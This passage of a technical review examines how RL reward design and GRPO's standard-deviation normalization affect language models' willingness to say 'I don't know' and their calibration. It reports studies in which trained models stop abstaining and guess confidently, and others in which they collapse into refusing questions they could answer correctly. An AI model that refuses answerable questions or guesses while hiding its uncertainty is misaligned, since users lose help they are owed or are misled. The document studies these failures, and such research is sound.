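If each problem had its own gate, the abstention rate on impossible problems would stay where it started. But a language model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose half the problems in a dataset have q = 0.6 and the other half are impossible. A single gate for all of them would respond to the average, 0.3, and the model would learn to answer the impossible half too. A real model can partly tell problems apart, so it falls between these two cases. The habit of answering should carry over most to impossible problems that look like solvable ones, and filtering out the impossible problems would not prevent this.

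The penalty for drifting from a reference model only weakly pulls the abstention rate back towards its starting value. In Che and colleagues' model with separate gates, the log-odds of answering settle at their starting value plus q/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. Even at β = 0.05, the log-odds rise by 6 for a problem with q = 0.3, which cuts an abstention rate of 30% to about 0.1%.

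Once abstentions are rare, they are also hard to bring back. If a model abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain an abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a failed attempt to teach abstention on open-ended questions to how rarely the starting model said "I don't know".

### The hallucination tax

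Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four models refused unanswerable questions before and after training on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used three tests:

- UMWP: 600 mathematical word problems that people had labelled unanswerable.
- SelfAware: 1,032 factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located.
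- SUM, short for Synthetic Unanswerable Math: 246 altered competition problems that people had checked.

To make the SUM problems, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable ones. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question itself. In one problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015, the model replaced that range with "some positive integers". Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 300 rewrites and judged 87% properly unanswerable.

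Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but refusal rates still fell substantially after training for every model on all three tests, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on UMWP, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. Even before training, the models seldom refused, averaging at most about 20% across the tests.

Song and colleagues trained with PPO and sampled one response per problem, so there were no groups. Their result shows that a correctness-only reward can make a model stop abstaining even when rewards are not normalized by a group's mean and standard deviation.

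They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. On solvable problems, "I don't know" still earned 0. The table compares models trained on the original data with models trained on the mixture. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy |
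|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, but their accuracy fell by two to four points. For three of the models, the largest drop on any test was seven to ten points, on an AMC test with only 40 questions. The smallest model needed more unanswerable examples. When they made up 30% of its training problems, it refused unanswerable questions about 90% of the time, and its accuracy on solvable problems stayed about the same.

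The proportion of unanswerable problems matters partly because it changes how much reward a model can earn by refusing everything. With 10% unanswerable problems, a model that refused everything would earn an average reward of 0.1, while one that answered everything would earn 0.9 times its accuracy on solvable problems. Blanket refusal would earn more only if that accuracy were below 11%, so most models can gain from refusing only if they learn which problems to refuse. With 50% unanswerable problems, blanket refusal earns at least as much as blanket answering. Accuracy at that proportion fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, although these models also had half as many solvable problems to learn from.

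Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty, citing the improvement on SelfAware, which is far from mathematics. But a model that refused every factual question would also score near 100% on that test, and the study included no answerable questions outside mathematics. Models could also earn the reward by saying "I don't know" without giving a reason. *Abstain-R1* (2026) later used GRPO on the same training problems and required the model to identify the missing information or ask for it.

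### The same loss under GRPO

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *TruthRL*, using GRPO with its division by the standard deviation. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and scored a correct answer +1 and everything else −1, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 under GRPO.

Without access to retrieved documents, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 15.4%. After training, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% incorrectly, and never abstained. Training therefore added almost five wrong answers for every additional correct one. When the researchers kept GRPO but scored abstentions above wrong answers, the model continued to abstain, so the reward caused the loss of abstention in this experiment.

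In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The prompt allowed "I don't know", but with no penalty for errors, the trained model almost never said it and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a moderate penalty, it learned to say "I don't know" on many of the hard puzzles.

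| Experiment | Training method | Group mean | Division | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UMWP | PPO | No | No | 30% | 8% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | Dr. GRPO | Yes | No | – | Near 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CRAG | GRPO | Yes | Yes | 15.4% | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, same model and test | Supervised | No | No | 15.4% | 0% |

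The last row shows a model that Wei and colleagues trained to reproduce the correct answer to every question, without any reinforcement learning. It also stopped abstaining. In all four of these runs, the training target never favours "I don't know".

The table can't show whether the division speeds up the loss of abstentions, because the models and tasks differ. No published experiment appears to compare abstentions with and without the division under a correctness-only reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) and the paper by Che and colleagues compare ways of computing advantages, but with rewards that penalize errors. A large effect seems unlikely, because the division can reweight mixed groups of eight by at most a factor of 1.5.

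### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or left out necessary information. For example, one question gives a dog's medicine in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but leaves out the dog's weight. A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

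In the best-known result, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Both learned by imitating written reasoning, not through reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of GRPO or of any reward.

A second comparison gives more direct evidence about rewards. Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a public version from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, supervised training and training on human preferences, then declined after the last, which used PPO with verifiable rewards. Like the training in Song and colleagues' study, this last stage did not use group normalization. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already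 dropped sharply during supervised training.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Both findings suggest that these models fail to abstain more from lack of habit than from an inability to notice a problem. In AbstentionBench's main tests, however, the researchers cut the reasoning off after 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, which may have discouraged abstention.

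### Newer models

AbstentionBench's original results cover models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old. Later tests suggest abstention remained weak, although they measure different things.

Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. These questions had answers, so the test measured whether models decline when unsure, not whether they recognize an impossible problem.

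AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge, also scores abstentions above errors. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models tested had negative scores when a wrong answer subtracted as many points as a correct one added. Those models gave more wrong answers than correct ones and would have scored higher by never answering.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran AbstentionBench on three proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. An eight-billion-parameter model trained to abstain did better than all three on questions with no known answer.

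The most recent evidence is *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The 300 unanswerable questions were about features documented only after March 2025, later than the documents the models could search, so the correct response was to admit not knowing. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the real figure is 4). Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8, while Qwen3 32B answered that the item didn't exist and therefore gave 0 points.

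Neither newer nor larger models were significantly better at admitting ignorance. Thirteen of the models could run with or without extended reasoning. When they had no documents to search, turning reasoning on made eight of them admit ignorance less often, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none do so more often. Where models stopped admitting ignorance, they mostly claimed instead that the item didn't exist. Thakur and colleagues count such claims as failures, because a model cannot know what was added to the game after its training. The findings about reasoning and release date change under a more lenient rule that counts these claims as abstentions.

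The reasoning comparison uses the same model weights both times, so it shows the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training. Reinforcement learning could therefore reduce abstention indirectly by teaching models to reason for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave s1.1 a larger reasoning budget. Its accuracy rose, while its abstention on unanswerable math problems stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset.

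### Other possible causes

Song and colleagues' prompts offered "I don't know" both before and after training, so prompting can't explain the fall in abstention they measured. Keeping that option matters because a prompt that demands an answer could make any model look unwilling to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews evidence that how a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stated penalty for an error. In one case, an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B decline most questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a system prompt that described when not to answer.

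The training data are a more plausible cause. If every problem has an answer, a model can learn that it should always give one. But the effect of the data also depends on the reward. Adding unanswerable problems helps only if the verifier accepts "this has no answer", because otherwise every response to them scores 0. Song and colleagues changed the problems and the reward at once, so their experiment shows that the combination works but not what either change would do alone.

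The same gap exists outside mathematics. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers train leading search agents, which look for evidence before answering, mostly with right-or-wrong rewards. Such an agent earns 0 for reporting that the evidence is insufficient, even when it is.

A low abstention rate in a finished model doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it. The model may rarely have abstained in the first place, or supervised training may have reduced its abstention, as in Wei and colleagues' supervised run. To attribute a drop to reinforcement learning, researchers need to measure abstention immediately before and after that stage, using the same prompt.

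## What happens when abstention is rewarded

The usual three-way reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the penalty. If an answer is right with probability q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q)L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct, q, is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Che and colleagues call this cut-off Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 82% with 4.5, and 90% with 9. A correctness-only reward has no penalty, so the threshold is 0 and guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being correct.

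The threshold is optimal for someone who knows q and can decide each question separately. But training computes advantages within groups and updates parameters that all questions share, and either can lead the model to a different threshold.

### How the division cancels the penalty

When every answer to a problem fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of a length penalty. In a group with w wrong answers and G − w abstentions, it cancels L in the same way, which leaves

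A(abstention) = +√(w/(G − w))

A(wrong) = −√((G − w)/w)

For seven wrong answers and one abstention, the advantages are:

| Penalty | Abstention, mean-only | Wrong, mean-only | Abstention, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | +3.94 | −0.56 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 9 | +7.88 | −1.13 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards, so under GRPO the size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Even in those groups, it has less effect than under a method that only subtracts the mean. In a group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, raising the penalty from 1 to 4.5 increases an abstention's advantage from +0.25 to +2 when only the mean is subtracted, but from +0.30 to +0.79 under GRPO.

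### When answers become rare

As a model learns to abstain, more and more groups contain a single answer among abstentions. In a group of eight, GRPO gives that lone answer +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Its average advantage is

2.65q − 2.65(1 − q) = 2.65(2q − 1)

This is positive whenever q is above one half. Even if the trainer chose a penalty of 4.5, the model learns as if the penalty were 1.

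If the model would get a question right 70% of the time and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. When only one response in the group answers, a mean-only method gives it an average advantage of −0.57, which correctly discourages answering, but GRPO gives it +1.06, which encourages answering. The same reversal happens for every question the model would get right between 50% and 82% of the time.

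GRPO pushes the model to answer these questions more often only until answers are common enough for a group to contain several. The penalty then matters again, and GRPO pushes the answer rate back down. Che and colleagues calculate that if the model could decide each question separately, its answer rate on these questions would settle at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, so it would depend on the group size G and not on the penalty.

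When the model answers somewhat more often, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the threshold unchanged but weakens the effect of raising the penalty. For a question with q = 0.3 that the model answers 5% of the time, raising the penalty from 1 to 50 makes the plain policy gradient's push towards abstaining 87 times as strong. With GRPO and groups of 256, the push only about doubles.

Che and colleagues tested these predictions on a trained four-parameter head rather than a whole language model. The head used one fixed signal from inside a Qwen model to decide whether to give an answer that the model had generated in advance. Below a certain answer rate, changing the penalty changed the push by no more than the tolerance they had set. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered this threshold by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

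### How a model can come to refuse everything

Three-way rewards can also fail in a way that doesn't require the division. Recall the gate that lets the model answer with probability s, and let v be the log-odds of answering. Write m for the average points from answering, q − (1 − q)L. If the trainer also penalizes drift from a reference model with strength β, the gradient for one question is

s(1 − s) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

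where v₀ is the starting value of v. If answering loses points, m is negative and training lowers v. The drift penalty should then pull v back, and the term β(v − v₀) does grow as v falls. But the factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so the pull back towards answering fades along with the reward signal.

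With a separate gate for each question, this would only slow training. Each gate would settle where the bracket is zero, at v₀ + m/β. For small β, the model would then answer the questions above Chow's threshold and abstain on the rest. A shared gate responds to the average across questions. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, and the model is right 25% of the time on the hard four fifths of the questions and 95% of the time on the easy fifth. Answering then scores an average of −3.125 points on a hard question and +0.725 on an easy one, or −2.36 overall, so the gate closes and the model stops answering the easy questions too.

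Che and colleagues prove that this collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share a gate that reads a bounded confidence signal, so losses on hard questions also reduce answers to easy ones.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. An unbounded confidence signal, for example, lets the gate separate easy questions from hard ones soon enough to recover.

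The collapse can look like progress on a training chart, because a model that answers everything starts with a negative average reward, which rises towards 0 as the model stops answering. The drift penalty barely offsets this gain. For a model that initially answers 88% of questions, the penalty for refusing all of them is about 2.1β, or 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. Adding an entropy term doesn't help, because its effect also fades as answers disappear. Measuring drift in the opposite direction would help, because that penalty grows without limit as the model stops giving answers that the reference model would give.

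### Why resampling does not help

Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups that give no signal, does not rescue a model that has almost stopped answering. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight consist entirely of abstentions, so the trainer has to generate about 125 groups for each one it keeps. The average update is then about 125 times as large but takes about 125 times as many responses, so the model collapses after the same number of responses and in fewer training steps. Resampling also weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward, because the penalty applies once per step.

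This proof covers filters that discard only groups with no signal. *DAPO*'s rule, taken literally, would also discard groups that contain both wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Training on those groups always pushes the model toward abstaining, so discarding them might slow the collapse, but it would also stop the model from learning to abstain on problems it always fails.

### The collapse in language models

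Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse by training all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5. The first token of each response had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing. The model's initial accuracy was between 15% and 35% on four fifths of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest.

They then tracked 500 separate questions that the model could reliably answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from practically 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right.

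A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 1, so the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones in the original experiment.

All these runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the collapse can happen without that division. The theory uses a plain policy gradient without groups, which suggests the collapse can also happen without the group mean, but the experiment didn't test that.

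In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the collapse eventually reversed. This model was already cautious, and when it had the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it knew. Its median probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. By step 8,000 the median was back at 1, although the mean was only 0.65. Many training runs end long before step 6,000, so they would stop before a recovery this late.

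The researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. Both models came from the same family, and the researchers didn't test models that can refuse in their own words at any point in a response, as a chatbot normally would.

### Abstaining only after training

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, so every response provides something to learn from. The reward combines correctness with a scoring rule for confidence. The system abstains only in use, when the reported confidence is below Chow's threshold. An operator could change the penalty later by moving the threshold, without retraining the model.

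Correctness has to count for more than the confidence score. Otherwise the model could gain points on a hard question by making sure its answer is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

The 1.5B model was trained this way on the same mixture of questions. On questions it could usually get right, the share it would answer at a confidence threshold of 82% rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model ended up answering 98% of such questions, with 94% accuracy. Both models' confidence came from a simple readout of their internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model could learn to state its confidence in words.

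### Successes with a penalty of 1

Other researchers have trained models with three-way rewards without making them refuse every question. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. On CRAG questions with retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

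In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same reward and algorithm on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with much worse results. Abstention rose quickly early in training, often until the model abstained on every question. Their final Qwen2.5-7B model abstained on 83.0% of the test questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 23.0% before training to 11.9%.

Both groups also trained models with a correctness-only reward, so the two rewards can be compared with GRPO held fixed. In the table, the CRAG rows come from Wei and colleagues and the Natural Questions rows from Gao and colleagues. The second column shows how often the untrained model was right when it attempted an answer. Each arrow goes from the result with the correctness-only reward to the result with the three-way reward.

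| Test and model | Attempts right before training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions with three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG with documents, Qwen | 56% | 53.7% → 50.4% | 45.3% → 17.3% | 32.3% |
| CRAG with documents, Llama | 53% | 60.3% → 56.6% | 39.5% → 19.4% | 24.0% |
| CRAG without documents, Llama | 47% | 42.8% → 38.7% | 57.2% → 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 41% | 56.3% → 34.9% | 43.7% → 11.5% | 53.6% |
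| CRAG without documents, Qwen | 39% | 35.3% → 24.9% | 64.5% → 8.7% | 66.4% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 34% | 37.0% → 11.9% | 63.0% → 5.1% | 83.0% |

The three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by three to four points where the untrained model's attempts were right about half the time or more, and by 10 to 25 points where they were right less often. Che and colleagues give a similar explanation for the successes. With a penalty of 1, Chow's threshold is 50%, and they think the training data in these studies may have been easy enough for answering everything to break even. GRPO's distortion is also harmless at that penalty, since the effective penalty is already 1. They add that a rising average reward in a short run doesn't rule out a collapse, because the reward would also rise during a collapse.

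This explanation doesn't fully fit the Llama model on CRAG without documents. The version trained only on correctness answered everything and got 42.8% right, so if accuracy in training was similar, answering everything lost points. Yet the version trained with the three-way reward answered 55% of the questions. The comparison across rows is also only rough, because the studies used different training data and a model that is right less often should abstain more anyway.

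A model can score higher under the three-way reward even after losing so many correct answers. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the Qwen model would score −26 points after correctness-only training and about +7 after training with the three-way reward. Whether this is an improvement for users depends on whether a wrong answer harms them as much as a correct one helps them.

### Groups that always favour abstention

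Gao and colleagues attribute the excessive caution to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common groups with any influence on abstention. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes the advantages in these groups independent of how much better abstaining scores than a wrong answer, so trainers can't weaken the push toward abstaining by making that difference smaller. But they didn't train a model without this division, so their experiments don't show how much it contributes to the caution.

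Their remedy changes the reward according to what the group contains. If at least one answer is correct, correct answers earn +1 and everything else, including abstentions, earns −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. The first stage of training applies a correctness-only reward to part of the data. That reward gives no signal in groups without a correct answer, so the model can improve its answers before it learns to be cautious. The second stage applies the new reward to all the data.

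With Llama, this raised correct answers on Natural Questions from 34.9% under the fixed three-way reward to 42.7%, and wrong answers from 11.5% to 16.7%, so about 60% of the additional answers were correct. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions the model had not trained on, correct answers rose from 39.0% to 57.7% and wrong answers from 4.0% to 9.5%.

The method has no fixed threshold for counting a question as answerable, because a larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer. Even one lucky guess makes the method penalize abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

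### The choice of reward and verifier

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With an abstention reward of a, answering pays when q is above (1 + a)/2. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
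| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the reward for abstaining rose, even with the division. This must have come from groups containing correct, wrong and abstaining responses, since the size of the reward cancels out in the others. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. The answers the model gave up were therefore about 63% correct, which is reasonable for a threshold of 75%.

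The verifier mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of the questions, abstained on nearly all the others and got essentially none right. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Measured accuracy would then have been much lower than true accuracy, and below the threshold.

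### Adjusting for difficulty

In the *TIAR* method, Pan and colleagues adjust the incentive to abstain for each question. They estimate the model's accuracy, p̂, as the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering earns 2p̂ − 1 points on average, so they take the ideal reward for abstaining to be the opposite, 1 − 2p̂. This is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

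Putting this number directly into the reward causes a "coupling problem". The advantages in a group share a mean and a standard deviation, so changing the reward for abstentions also changes the advantages of correct and wrong answers. TIAR avoids this by first computing ordinary GRPO advantages, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, and then adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of the abstentions only.

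Suppose a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. Then p̂ is 0.25, and the adjustment is +0.5:

| Response | Advantage with a fixed reward of 0 | With a reward of 0.5 | With TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.89 | +1.26 | +1.89 |
| Wrong | −1.13 | −1.26 | −1.13 |
| Abstention | +0.38 | +0.63 | +0.88 |

A higher abstention reward directly weakens the signal from the only correct answer by a third. Part of the drop comes from the mean reward, which rises from −0.25 to 0. The rest comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which also rises and so shrinks the gap between correct and wrong answers from 3.02 to 2.53. Without that division, the gap would stay at 2 whatever abstentions earned.

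When Pan and colleagues changed the reward directly, average accuracy on AbstentionBench was 0.76 points lower than with the fixed reward. The F1 score for abstention, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified, was 0.15 points higher. Both differences are small, and they ran each method only once.

The gains from TIAR are also small. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had a better F1 score than the fixed reward on 17 of the benchmark's 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same. Neither method made the model refuse everything. On UMWP, a set of math word problems that Song and colleagues also used, the TIAR model declined to answer 64% of the unanswerable problems, and 99% of its abstentions were justified. Training lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions, although Che and colleagues' models had collapsed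 within ten steps.

### Rewarding an explanation

The methods above use questions that have answers and reward the model for recognizing which ones it doesn't know. *Abstain-R1* instead labels each training problem as answerable or unanswerable and uses different rewards for the two kinds:

| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
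| "I don't know" with a correct explanation | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" without one | −1 | +0.3 |

A correct explanation identifies what is missing. For example, in one problem the task is to find x² + y, but only x is defined, so the model should point out that y is undefined. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference. Every response can also earn a point for following the required format.

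Dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase the difference between a reward of 0.3 and a reward of 1. If seven responses invent an answer and one says "I don't know" with a poor explanation, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, as long as all eight follow the format. It would get the same advantage with a good explanation. Explanation quality affects the advantages only when the group contains explanations of different quality.

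The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 written examples, then used GRPO on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable problems. Refusals on unanswerable test questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of all unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%.

The rise in accuracy hides a cost. When the researchers left out the unanswerable training data, accuracy on answerable questions reached 67.5%, but refusals on unanswerable ones fell to 4.4%. Learning to abstain therefore cost about ten points of accuracy, compared with two to four points in Song and colleagues' 10% mixture. The penalty for needless abstention also made a large difference:

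| Reward for "I don't know" on an answerable problem | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless "I don't know" | Refusals on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement in refusals did not come from reinforcement learning. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's refusal rate to 59.2%, and the supervised stage alone raised it to 51.9%. All the reinforcement learning runs used group normalization, so they don't show whether subtracting the group mean or dividing by the standard deviation helped or harmed abstention.

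Thakur and colleagues tested the finished model on their Minecraft questions, along with two models that another project, Trust-Align, had also trained to abstain. All three abstained more often than the models they were built from, but attempted fewer of the questions they could have answered. With retrieved documents, Trust-Align's three-billion-parameter model abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

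Thakur and colleagues then compared the three models with others that had not been trained to abstain. Among models that attempted answerable questions at the same rate, the trained ones were about as good at abstaining when they should as the best of the others. The training had made them abstain more often, but had not clearly improved their ability to tell which questions they could answer.

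## How normalization affects calibration and overconfidence

A language model's confidence can mean a number it states, such as "70% likely", or the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. Training can change one without changing the other. The strongest evidence against dividing by the standard deviation comes from experiments in which models state forecasts of outside events. When models rate their own answers, rewarding only correctness is the more likely cause of poor calibration.

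### Forecasts of uncertain events

In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments, the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.9 earns log 0.9 = −0.11 if the event occurs and log 0.1 = −2.30 if it doesn't. Over many events, the average reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was a minimal model that chose one forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each question. Under GRPO, it learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below.

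The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B on results from a real laboratory study in which biologists used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time and recorded how the cells changed. The model read the name of a gene and a list of 15 other genes that characterize a type of change, then estimated the percentage chance of a strong effect. Half the examples had a strong effect, and the test used genes the model had not seen in training.

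| Training method | Synthetic task, ECE | Synthetic task, accuracy | CRISPR task, ECE | CRISPR task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differs because it only measures whether a forecast falls on the right side of 0.5. Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change its accuracy but makes it badly overconfident. The synthetic error of 0.239 is about what one would expect from a forecaster who always says 0.01 or 0.99. In categories with true rates above 0.5, the average true rate is about 0.75, which is 0.24 below a forecast of 0.99.

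Extreme forecasts also lose information about which events are more likely. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that occurred had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting half. On the synthetic task, AUROC was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it. On the CRISPR task, it was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it.

All four methods used the same reward, so the reward alone does not cause the overconfidence. The group mean doesn't cause it either, because RLOO and GRPO without standard deviation division also compare forecasts within a group but don't produce overconfidence. That leaves division by the standard deviation as the remaining explanation. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the clipping in the synthetic task and found no effect on calibration.

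GRPO would probably have had a smaller error in the CRISPR experiment if its training had stopped sooner. The researchers tested every method after 180 training steps, when the other three had their best validation rewards, but GRPO's validation reward had started falling much earlier.

### Why the division favours extreme forecasts

All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. GRPO divides by one spread of rewards if the event happens and by another if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The table shows how much larger the advantage of the 0.9 forecasts is:

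| Method | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| GRPO | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

Under the logarithmic reward, the overconfident 0.9 forecast loses more than four times as much relative to 0.7 when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does, so 0.7 is the better forecast on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal, so 0.9 wins because the event happens more often than not. By the same arithmetic, 0.99 would then beat 0.9. The same cancellation removes the size of the penalty for wrong answers from groups with only two different rewards.

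For larger groups with many different forecasts, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula. Let r(c, 1) be the reward for forecast c if the event happens and r(c, 0) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's forecasts in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations. If p is the true probability, the expected GRPO advantage of forecast c is about

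p · (r(c, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(c, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

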